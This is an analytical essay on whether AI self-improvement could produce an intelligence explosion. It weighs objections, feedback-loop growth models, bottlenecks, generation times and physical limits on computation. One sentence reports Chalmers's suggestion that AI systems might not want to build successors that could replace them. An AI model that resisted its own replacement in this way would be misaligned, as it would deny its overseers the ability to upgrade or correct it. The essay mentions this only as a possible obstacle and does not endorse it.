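Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, citing an estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. He also objects to treating chip capacity as intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

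The objection about effort is weaker than it first appears. Doubling every two years, chip capacity grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Even with 18 times the effort, each added transistor took less than a hundred-thousandth of the work it had taken at the start. Recalcitrance, measured per transistor, fell almost as steeply as Bostrom's model requires.

The more damaging problem is the choice of unit. Bostrom's model also assumes that a machine with twice the intelligence does twice as much useful research, and nobody has shown that a machine with twice the transistors does so. On a scale where research output does double with intelligence, past progress would probably look much slower. Bostrom needs both assumptions to hold on the same scale, and Moore's law does not provide one.

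Bostrom gives other reasons to expect low recalcitrance, which Thorstad finds either too modest or too speculative. One is that training an AI on the whole Library of Congress would improve it, but Thorstad replies that people already have the library and it has improved their abilities only to a limited extent. Another is that a single insight might produce superintelligence, but Thorstad says Bostrom offers no evidence that such an insight is likely.

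Thorstad also argues more generally that rapid, sustained growth is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and that a curve is not enough. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the world's accelerating population growth to an infinite population by 2026. Population growth has slowed instead, and the world has a little over eight billion people.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first, and argues that a better angler faces the same pond. Many people who expect an intelligence explosion accept this and include it in their models. They disagree with Thorstad about whether ideas become harder to find faster than AI systems get better at finding them.

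Another of Thorstad's reasons is that large increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power produced linear gains. The choice of scale matters here too, because chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad asks his opponents for a measure of performance that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, which appeared after his paper, is a candidate.

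Much of his case is against the claim that AI will quickly become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He concedes that diminishing returns may pose little threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Someone who expects AI research to run several times faster for a few years could accept most of his argument.

### Obstacles outside the loop

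Thorstad's two remaining reasons concern the fourth premise. Physical limits will eventually slow any path to better AI, and bottlenecks may slow it much sooner. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest is unchanged, the whole process runs only ten times faster. In a smaller example from the LessWrong post, a programmer spends 5 per cent of the day finding the right place in the code. A perfect tool for that task would make the programmer only about 5 per cent faster.

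Yudkowsky answers that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy did not stop growing when it ran short of wheat in the Middle Ages. But doing so takes time, and the outcome depends on which process remains slow. Even a firm tenfold limit would leave room for AI research to accelerate greatly.

The futurist Anders Sandberg listed seven things that might limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, tries to answer them all. The table combines economic growth and investment, as their essay does.

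| Possible limit | Loosemore and Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and investment | A working human-level AI would attract money from companies and rival governments whatever the state of the economy. |
| Slow experiments | More intelligent researchers would find faster ways to get the same information. |
| Complex software | The AI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware. |
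| Scarce hardware | If the first AI needed a supercomputer, the explosion would start slowly and gather pace as costs fell. |
| Bandwidth | Research has many separate parts, so copies of the AI could work without constantly exchanging data. |
| Light-speed delays | Brain signals are so slow that electronic ones could be a thousand times faster before the delays mattered. |

Their answer about experiments is the most important because it bears on whether more thinking can replace other inputs. They note that laboratories complain about the cost and shortage of good scientists, not about nature being too slow. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if science had reached the limits of both talent and experimental speed at the same time.

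No coincidence is needed, though, because a sensible laboratory divides its budget between scientists and equipment so that an extra pound spent on either brings the same benefit. More of either would then help, but if the laboratory hired far more scientists without buying more equipment, they would have to queue to use it. The complaints show that talent is scarce, but not how much a thousandfold increase in talent alone would achieve.

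The answer about software replaces one difficulty with others, because faster hardware requires its own research and factories, and an AI that thinks faster still has to wait for results from outside. The point about copying is stronger. People must train every new human expert from the beginning, whereas an expert AI could be copied as soon as there were enough computers to run the copies.

Loosemore and Goertzel also make a much weaker claim than Bostrom does. They count any rise to between 100 and 1,000 times the human level as an explosion, even if it takes a century. A bottleneck that stretched Bostrom's 18 months into several decades would refute his forecast but not theirs.

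The economist Robin Hanson raised a different doubt, about whether one system could pull ahead of everyone else, and debated it with Yudkowsky in 2008. According to *Why AI may not foom*, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a chain reaction in a pile of uranium, which depends on the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If that number is 0.9994, the reaction dies away, and only about 0.25% of it remains after 10,000 generations. If it is 1.0006, the reaction grows about 400-fold over the same period. A slight improvement to an AI might likewise carry it over a threshold.

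The comparison with a nuclear reactor shows how a small change can have a large effect, but not how quickly AI would improve. Neutron activity in the first reactor doubled every two minutes because of how quickly uranium releases neutrons. The time between generations of AI depends instead on how long it takes to design, train and test a successor.

Hanson expected AI to improve through many small details rather than a few great insights. He also thought that ideas would leak between companies as staff changed jobs and met at conferences, so the gains would spread across an economy. The LessWrong post illustrates what gradual progress could mean with an AI that matches all the world's AI researchers after 80 years of their work. In its first year, the AI adds one year's worth of progress to the existing 80, a gain of 1.25 per cent. At that rate, its software would take more than half a century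 to double in quality.

This calculation assumes that each of the 80 years of research adds the same amount of quality. If quality had been doubling every few years before the AI arrived, an AI that only matched the researchers would keep it doubling at the same rate. The calculation also holds the hardware fixed, although in the post's own model quadrupling the hardware quadruples the AI's intelligence.

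Hanson's point about leaking ideas is more robust, but it concerns who benefits from the loop, not how strong the loop is. If AI systems at many companies help improve one another, the feedback could still accelerate progress across the industry. It would be less likely to leave one company or machine in control.

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation. People may decide not to build more capable systems, or may prevent others from doing so, and AI systems may not want to create successors that could replace them. The self-improvement loop would work just as well in these cases, but people or AI systems would have chosen not to run it, or to run it more slowly.

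### A loop of unknown strength

The modest form of the second premise, that a more capable designer is more likely to find better designs if they exist, is close to certain. The first premise was a forecast when Chalmers wrote, and he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. AI systems now do part of the work of designing AI, but the full argument requires them to do all of it.

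The third and fourth premises are empirical. Whether they hold depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find, how much each extra bit of capability helps, and how badly a shortage of chips or experiments would hold research back. Philosophers can show that these quantities matter, but measuring them requires research on AI. The fourth premise needs to hold only for as long as the explosion lasts.

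A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley suggested a parody that illustrates the difference. In it, a superteacher is someone we train to be better at every kind of teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

Teachers do train teachers, so the loop in the parody has existed for thousands of years, without an explosion in teaching ability. Chalmers suggests some reasons. Nobody knows how to train a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. The capacity of the human brain may also limit how far the process can go. AI may well differ on this last point, because engineers can give an AI more memory and processing power. But it is as unclear for AI as it is for teachers whether a 10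 per cent improvement in one generation would lead to at least another 10 per cent in the next.

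## Growth models: when feedback accelerates and when it fades

Growth models turn the question of whether one gain leads to another into a question about a single number. The simplest is a differential equation that relates how fast a technology improves to the level it has already reached:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is the amount it gains per year, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r is an elasticity, which means that when the level is 1 per cent higher, the technology improves r per cent faster. If r is zero, there is no feedback and the technology gains the same amount every year. As before, the percentage growth rate falls over time if r is below one and rises if r is above one.

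The table shows how long the technology takes to reach various levels if it starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

| Level reached | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 100 | 18 years | 4.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000 | 61 years | 6.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1,998 years | 13.8 years | 1.998 years |

All three technologies start out improving at the same speed. The slowest takes three years longer than the fastest to reach a level of 10, but 59 years longer to reach 1,000. With r at 0.5, the first doubling takes ten months and the doubling from 500 to 1,000 takes more than 18 years. With r at 1.5, those doublings take seven months and less than ten days.

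The times in the last column never exceed two years. When r is above one, doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. This is called singular growth. The level becomes infinite at the date A₀^(1−r) ÷ k(r−1), where A₀ is the starting level. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use the same formula as the latest possible date for any technology that improves at least as fast as kA^r. They add that no such date exists if r is one or below and k is bounded.

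In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) recalls his surprise that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce infinity. He writes the exponent as (n+1)/n, which puts the infinite point at time n. In the table's units, that point comes after one year with an exponent of 2, ten years with 1.1, and a hundred years with 1.01.

Growth can be faster than exponential, however, without reaching infinity in a finite time. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, A reaches 1,000 after 2.3 years, a million after 3.0 and a trillion after 3.7. It squares itself about every eight months but remains finite at every date. Such growth could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number, because they learned a little from each other. Ord admits that this is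 a narrow case, since a slight increase in the difficulty of research would slow the growth to below exponential.

### Where the exponent comes from

The power law does not explain why r has one value and not another. The economist Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 that links it to research:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most one, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 52 per cent. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is positive, the exponent on A is below one, so A's percentage growth rate falls when L stays fixed.

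Technology can still grow steadily if the number of researchers keeps rising. In the long run, the growth rate of technology, A, equals λ/β times the growth rate of research labour, L. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, technology grows by 6 per cent a year if research labour grows by 4 per cent a year.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. Research labour is then the computing power C multiplied by A. Putting CA in place of L gives

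dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent on A has risen by λ. In the example it goes from 0.6 to 1.2, so progress that would have faded with a fixed human workforce now accelerates with a fixed stock of chips. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.9, the exponent rises only from 0.1 to 0.7, and AI slows the fading without stopping it. In this model, full automation leads to self-sustaining acceleration only if λ is greater than β.

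People and AI will probably share research work for some time. If the two kinds of labour can replace each other completely, the exponent becomes 1 − β + λs, where s is AI's share of research labour. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, AI would have to supply more than two-thirds of the labour before progress sustained its own acceleration. A company could therefore get much useful research from AI while its feedback loop was still too weak to sustain acceleration.

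Ord points out that this is a model of an efficiency explosion, not strictly an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on improving its own intelligence. But the model may be too optimistic in applying the same λ to thousands of human researchers and to millions of copies of one AI model, which may duplicate each other's work more than people do.

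### Adding up the loops

The condition from Cunningham and colleagues covers many more arrangements because it does not need fixed exponents. As in the steam engine example, one multiplies the elasticities along each loop and then adds the products. AI has at least two loops. In the first, existing algorithms directly make new ones easier or harder to find, which contributes 1 − β in Jones's equation. The second is the core loop through AI capability.

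Suppose the direct loop has a strength of 0.6, algorithms that are 1 per cent more efficient make AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and AI that is 1 per cent more capable finds improvements 0.6 per cent faster. The core loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. The two loops total 0.9, which is below 1, so progress fades. If AI takes over more of the research, so that AI that is 1 per cent more capable finds improvements 1 per cent faster, the core loop's strength rises to 0.5 and the total to 1.1. Progress then accelerates with no further increase in staff or chips.

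Cunningham and colleagues also rearrange the condition by dividing the core loop by one minus the direct loop. In the example this gives 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 0.75, before the change and 0.5 ÷ 0.4, or 1.25, after it. The rearranged figure passes one at exactly the same point as the total, but it is easier to estimate because it splits into three factors:

loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

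The return to research is the long-run percentage gain in efficiency from each 1 per cent increase in research effort. Economists can estimate it from past growth. In Jones's equation it is λ/β. If AI labour replaces all human labour and rises in proportion to efficiency, the other two factors multiply to one, and the condition is again that λ is greater than β.

### Bottlenecks and narrow gains

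The elasticities can change as a technology improves. Cunningham and colleagues list several inputs that might run short, including human labour, data, and the chips needed to train models, run AI researchers or test their ideas. If AI capability cannot make up for the shortage, each further gain in capability adds less to research.

Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. At first, making that process 1 per cent more efficient raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 per cent. After AI has made it ten times as efficient, it uses only 5 of the remaining 55 units, so another 1 per cent gain raises overall efficiency by just 0.09 per cent. A core loop that contributed 1.2 to the total at the start would now contribute about 0.22.

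Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because one component is close to its limit. For example, if the basic routines that run on a chip already reach 50 per cent of its possible speed, they can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as when engineers try to make a finished model run faster. Testing a new model architecture takes far more resources.

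A shortage of training compute could stop capability from growing even while algorithms were still improving. In an extreme case from the paper's appendix, capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 10, capability rises with A until A reaches 10. After that, capability stays at 100 until T increases, however much the algorithms improve.

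More capable AI might earn the money for those chips. Its owner can then buy more computing power and data, which make the next AI more capable. If this economic loop were strong enough, capability could accelerate even without better algorithms. This would not meet the strict definition of self-sustaining acceleration, which holds computing power fixed, but in the wider model the growth in computing power comes from the AI itself. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower. These loops depend on sales, investment, and the construction of factories and data centres.

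Acceleration might also be confined to narrow tasks. The core loop needs AI that is good at finding better algorithms, and such AI might improve little at law, management or laboratory biology. Suppose the loops add up to 1.2, so algorithmic progress accelerates, but each 1 per cent gain in efficiency also makes further gains 0.3 per cent less useful for other work. The figure for other work is then 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9. Because this is below 1, growth in those abilities slows down while AI research speeds up.

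If so, rapid gains in programming would be good evidence about the core loop but weaker evidence about what AI will soon do elsewhere. Likewise, slow progress in most of the economy would not show that the core loop was weak. Cunningham and colleagues add that a narrow system might discover something of general use, such as a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, and so end the imbalance.

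### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter loops

In all these equations, each tiny gain speeds up research immediately. Ord objects that real loops take time, and compares them to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Listeners rarely notice steps that short, but a step in AI development may last months or years.

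His argument starts with a loop that always takes the same time. If A_n is the level after n trips and f(A_n) is what the next trip adds, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Only a finite number of trips can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the level is finite at every date, however steeply f rises. If each trip adds the square of the present level, yearly trips take the level from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The solution to the corresponding differential equation, dA/dt = A², also starts at 1 but becomes infinite after one year.

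Ord then lets the generation time, which is the time one trip around the loop takes, become shorter. Infinitely many trips fit into a finite period only if their generation times add up to a finite total, so the times must shrink towards zero fast enough. If the first trip takes a year and each later trip takes half as long as the one before, the total is two years. Trips of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, do not shrink fast enough, because their sum grows without limit.

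Infinite growth also requires the total gain from all the trips to have no upper limit. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if both conditions hold. A loop that adds just one unit per trip can reach infinity in finite time if its trips shorten fast enough, but if the time per trip falls only as 1/n, even gains that grow at an astronomical rate are not enough.

Solomonoff's speed explosion meets both conditions. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff expected self-improving AI between 1991 and 2045. In his example, as Ord retells it, successive doublings take 2, 1, ½, ¼, … years, for a total of 4 years.

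Suppose now that designing, making and installing a new generation can never take less than a month. The table compares the two cases.

| Doublings completed | Speed | Months elapsed, no minimum | Months elapsed, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 8 | 256 | 47.8 | 49.5 |
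| 20 | 1,048,576 | just under 48 | 61.5 |

The minimum has no effect on the first five doublings. From the sixth onwards, speed doubles every month, so it grows exponentially, by a factor of 4,096 a year. If each generation instead took at least a year, computers would be only eight times as fast after four years, and their speed would then double every year.

Moravec's earlier model shows how much the delay matters even without a minimum. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by a constant factor. A constant number of human researchers adds knowledge steadily, so speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research and add knowledge in proportion to their speed, speed grows at a rate proportional to its own square. Starting from a doubling time of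 two years, it becomes infinite after about 2.9 years, compared with four in Solomonoff's model, because Moravec's computers benefit from every small gain at once instead of waiting for each doubling.

According to Ord, Moravec later found that speed need not rise exponentially from one generation to the next. If the first generation again takes two years, and the second is 4 times as fast, the third 9 times and the fourth 16 times, the whole infinite series takes about 3.3 years. If they are only 2, 3 and 4 times as fast, the total time grows without limit. Shrinking percentage gains therefore don't by themselves rule out reaching infinite speed in a finite time in such models, but a minimum generation time does.

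Ord's proof is convincing, but it rules out a conclusion that hardly anyone believes. The loop with yearly trips would pass ten trillion on its sixth trip, so its being finite would not matter to people living through it. The minimum generation time matters more in practice because it limits how many times AI can improve itself before reaching some other limit. Progress at a constant multiple of the present pace could still have severe effects. Ord notes that research running ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year.

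### Software, chip design and chip production

AI could improve itself through several feedback loops that take very different amounts of time. It could write better software for training and running models, design better chips for existing factories to make, or develop new ways of making chips. The table gives a rough time for one cycle of each loop. The chip design figure is a general industry estimate, and the others are from Ord.

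| What AI improves | Time for one trip |
|---|---|
| Scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) | Seconds |
| Pretraining (the long first stage of training) | Months |
| Chip design | Usually a year or more |
| Chip production, by a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography | Decades |

Extreme ultraviolet lithography prints the finest patterns on today's most advanced chips. Replacing it would require new science, machines and factories, and AI cannot produce all of these just by thinking faster. Even an existing factory takes months to turn a blank wafer into finished chips.

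Gains compound more often when a feedback loop is shorter. If a software loop takes six months and raises the level by 20 per cent each time, it multiplies the starting level by about 38 in ten years. To match that growth rate, a two-year chip-design loop would have to double the level each time, and a 20-year production loop would have to multiply it by almost 1,500.

A longer feedback loop can be more powerful than a shorter one. Ord expects an AI system that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside never changes. Pretraining can change the model, so it probably offers more room for improvement, even though each cycle takes far longer. Better chips help by letting a company run more AI researchers and experiments with the same software.

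Engineers can improve their software many times while they wait for a new chip, and the chip then speeds up their later software work. The software loop is therefore the most likely source of a sudden acceleration, while the chip loops may determine whether that acceleration can continue. If software research needs ever more computing power for experiments, even a very fast software loop will eventually slow to the pace of chip production.

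Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines the strength of a loop with its delay. His measure resembles the reproduction number of a disease, which is the number of people each patient infects:

R = χa/σ

In this formula, a is how much an improvement in AI capability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. When R is above one, a small gain leads to a larger gain in the next cycle. This condition is essentially the rearranged one from Cunningham and colleagues in different symbols, and Burtsev notes the close similarity.

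The delay limits how fast gains can amplify. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, adding staff and chips can bring amplification close to 1.5 times per cycle, or 2.25 times a year, but no higher. To go faster, the laboratory must shorten the cycle or raise R. In the basic model, extra resources speed up progress without changing R, so a well-funded laboratory can improve rapidly even while R is below one.

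In Burtsev's simulations, even weak feedback can speed up AI progress. Without feedback, AI reaches his arbitrary lower and upper capability thresholds after 24 and 96 years. With weak feedback, R never reaches one, but AI reaches the upper threshold after 74 years. With the strongest feedback he tries, AI reaches the two thresholds after 4.5 and 4.95 years. These times are not forecasts, because he chose most of the inputs for illustration. In every case, R ends up below one as research becomes harder, unless a new discovery makes further improvement possible.

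In the model, several laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none could alone. Suppose each unit of progress at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 more units there and 0.4 at the other. The feedback within each laboratory is below one, but the combined feedback is 1.1. Hanson's point that ideas leak between companies could therefore be a reason to expect faster progress across the industry, as well as a smaller lead for any one company.

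### How growth levels off

A minimum generation time limits the rate of growth, and a ceiling limits the level. The usual equation for exponential growth with a ceiling is the logistic:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. While A is much smaller than K, the term in brackets is close to one and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches K, the term falls towards zero.

Suppose A starts at 1, k is 1 per year, and the ceiling is 1,000. The technology reaches 100 after 4.7 years, less than six weeks later than it would with no ceiling. It reaches 900 after 9.1 years, compared with 6.8 without the ceiling, and 990 after 11.5 years, compared with 6.9. Someone who measured progress only up to a level of 100 would have little chance of detecting the ceiling, even though it was only ten times higher.

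Raising the ceiling tenfold, to 10,000, postpones the halfway point by only 2.3 years. When growth is exponential, a much higher ceiling extends the period of rapid growth only moderately. An estimate of the ceiling that is wrong by a factor of a thousand would shift the predicted halfway point by about seven years.

Ord combines the two limits into a sequence of phases. At first, people do all the research and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over, the loop shortens and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the loop cannot shorten further, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, capability nears a ceiling and levels off.

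This sequence assumes that each trip multiplies capability by a constant factor. If each trip added a constant amount instead, capability would grow linearly during the machine-speed phase. AI might also reach the ceiling before the loop became much shorter, leaving little or no machine-speed phase. Ord suggests that growth could level off at the limit of present chips, algorithms or training data, far below any limit on intelligence itself. A new kind of chip or algorithm might then start another round of growth.

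The acceleration in the second phase is temporary because it comes from the shift from human to machine research. It would end even if improvements never became harder to find. An observer in the middle of this phase might fit a curve that reaches infinity within a few years, even though growth is about to settle to a constant exponential rate.

### What a short record cannot show

A model shows what would happen if its equation stayed true, not whether it will, and a short record is rarely enough to choose between equations. With the same starting point and pace as before, A grows from 1 to 1,000 in 7.2 years with an exponent of 0.99, 6.9 years with an exponent of 1, and 6.7 years with an exponent of 1.01. Errors in measuring AI capability are much larger than these differences, yet A becomes infinite only with the exponent of 1.01, after a hundred years.

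A rising growth rate does not prove that growth is singular either. Ord considers a measure of AI that grows at a rate of 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after, which many people would take for the start of singular growth. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. It would increase about 1,300-fold in a year but never become infinite.

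Whether growth is singular depends on the whole curve, including levels that no AI has reached. A loop strength above one today is evidence for an acceleration and a strength below one is evidence against it, but the strength may fall at the next bottleneck or rise as AI learns to do more of the research. Ord therefore recommends looking at the current loop strength, how it is changing, and how much shorter the loop could become.

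Progress can look slower on a logarithmic scale, but singular growth, which becomes infinite by a finite date, is still visible because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite on the same date. Some measures, however, can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. A system that fails once in 100 tasks completes about 100 tasks between failures, and one that fails once in 1,000 completes about 1,000. If the second system stops failing altogether, its average number of tasks between failures becomes infinite, although its success rate has risen only from 99.9 to 100 per cent.

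An infinite time horizon on METR's measure would mean that an AI system could reliably complete tasks of the tested kind, however long they were. The system might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or at work that METR's tasks do not cover. A time horizon that shot up towards infinity would therefore be impressive, but it would not by itself be evidence of singular growth in intelligence.

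Generation time is easier to observe than gains in intelligence. A company knows how long it takes to train a model and put it to work on the next one, even if nobody can agree on how much more intelligent the new model is. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report these times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks whose answers can be checked.

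## Physical limits on computing

The level at which growth stops depends partly on physics. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later worked on brain research, raised this in 2008 as an objection to an intelligence explosion. He said a computer that could design even faster computers might speed up progress for a while, but would not lead to computers "faster than anything humans could ever build", because there are limits to how big and fast computers can be. If he is right, AI designers would reach the same limits as human designers, only sooner. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a page on LessWrong that quotes him, replies that the limits are real but "easily allow the intelligence required to transform the solar system". Neither passage gives figures for these limits, which would be needed to settle the disagreement.

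Hawkins added that exponential growth needs exponentially growing amounts of matter, energy and time. For most of the history of computing, this was not true of energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites measurements showing that the number of operations a computer performs per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. The 36 doublings in the first period alone allowed nearly 70 billion times as much computing from the same energy. Hawkins's claim about energy becomes true only when efficiency stops improving.

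No law of nature seems to forbid self-improvement outright. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, another forum post, compares it with perpetual motion machines, which thermodynamics rules out, and finds no similar proof against self-improvement. Evolution has no intelligence, yet it produced human brains from those of apes. Unlike a perpetual motion machine, a self-improving computer also draws energy from outside the whole time.

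### Whether computing has its own air resistance

A car needs about eight times the power to overcome air resistance at twice the speed. Computing as a whole has no such law, but a single processor comes close to one. Its power consumption is roughly

P = αCV²f

where f is the clock frequency, V the voltage, C the electrical capacitance of the circuits, and α the fraction of them that switch in each cycle. To run at a higher frequency, a chip usually needs a higher voltage. If voltage has to rise in proportion to frequency, power rises with the cube of frequency. This is a large part of the reason why clock speeds in personal computers stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, runs at only 1.83 billion cycles a second.

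Engineers responded by using more processors. Two processors can do twice as many operations as one for twice the power, whereas two cars go no faster than one. This works only when a task divides into parts that can run at the same time. A long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last would take as long as before.

### The minimum energy of an operation

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information has an unavoidable energy cost. To erase a bit is to reset it in such a way that nobody could work out its previous value. The minimum energy is

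E = k_B T ln 2

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, a warm room temperature, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule can therefore pay for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Cooling a computer on Earth does not reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. Each erasure at 3 kelvin takes a hundredth of the energy it takes at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 kelvin to 300, so the total is the same.

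An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit arithmetic operations a second and draws 700 watts, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Comparing this with Landauer's limit requires an assumption about how many bits an operation erases. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) assumes about ten for an operation on 8-bit numbers. Combining two such numbers into one loses eight bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. By the same reasoning, a 16-bit operation erases about 20 bits, which takes at least 5.7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The H100 uses about 12 million times that. The paper starts from a more efficient chip, which performs 10¹³ operations per joule, and estimates that it uses about three million times the minimum.

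Assuming that each operation erases only ten or twenty bits is optimistic. A real multiplier passes numbers through many logic gates, and ordinary gates discard information at each step. If a 16-bit operation erased 1,000 bits, the H100's gap would shrink from a factor of 12 million to about 250,000. Heat would also flip bits at random if a chip stored them with the minimum energy. Ho and colleagues expect reliable storage to take 10 to 100 times that minimum, which would reduce the gap to between 2,500 and 25,000.

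Reversible computing might use less energy than Landauer's limit, which applies only to operations that lose information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards, so it has to store intermediate results. It also has to switch slowly to save energy. No reversible processor competes with ordinary AI chips today.

### Matter, distance and heat

A computer's mass also limits how fast it can compute. In the 1960s the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined Einstein's E = mc² with quantum uncertainty and concluded that a mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram this is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd used a later theorem about how quickly any quantum system can change its state to derive a limit of 4E/h operations a second, where E is the system's energy. For one kilogram this is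 about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Lloyd's computer would have to turn all its mass into energy, and would run at hundreds of millions of degrees. If an H100 with its packaging weighs a kilogram, it falls short of Bremermann's limit by a factor of nearly 10³⁴. The forum post's remark that today's largest clusters "are not quite at this limit yet" greatly understates the gap. These limits are so distant that they are of little use for forecasting AI, just as the speed of light was of little use for forecasting cars.

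The speed of light limits computers long before it limits cars. Light travels 16 centimetres (c/f) in one clock cycle of an H100, and signals in wires are slower. A signal takes at least a millionth of a second, or more than 1,800 cycles, to cross a 300-metre data centre.

A computer therefore has to trade size against speed. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second and take 1.5 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain. Light covers 450 kilometres in that time, so a computer as wide as a small country could in principle coordinate its parts as quickly as a brain does. To coordinate them a million times faster, it would have to fit within 45 centimetres.

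Packing the parts together makes them harder to cool. The H100 gives off its 700 watts from about eight square centimetres of silicon, roughly ten times as much heat per unit of area as a kitchen hotplate. A solid cube of circuitry with sides of length L that produces q watts per unit of volume has to shed qL/6 watts per unit of surface area, so a cube twice as wide has to shed twice as much heat through every square centimetre. Coolant can flow through channels inside the cube, but the channels push the circuits further apart.

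Computers in space have to radiate their heat away. A surface at 300 kelvin radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre in orbit would need more than two square kilometres of radiator. Hotter surfaces radiate much more, but a hotter chip needs more energy to erase each bit and is less reliable.

The 2015 essay *Why Artificial Intelligence won't just be a bit smarter than humans*, which compares AI with cars, bases its "speed of light" limit on a combination of three factors: the size of the region in which information can come together quickly enough, the computation that fits inside it, and the entropy, in practice mostly waste heat, that has to leave it.

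### The brain as a proof of what is possible

Human thought does not require much power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and uses around 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years, which would cost about $530 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

Efficiency in operations per joule is much harder to compare, because nobody knows how many operations a brain performs. John Horgan (2008), a science journalist who is sceptical of an intelligence explosion, gives a common estimate in *The Consciousness Conundrum*. If the brain has a quadrillion synapses and each handles ten signals a second, it performs 10¹⁶ operations a second. The neurobiologist Steven Rose told him that the true figure might be many orders of magnitude higher, because genetic, hormonal and other processes may also compute. The table shows how much the efficiency comparison changes with the estimate.

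| Assumed brain operations per second | Operations per joule | Compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | about a third |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 35 times |
| 10¹⁶ (Horgan) | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 350 times |
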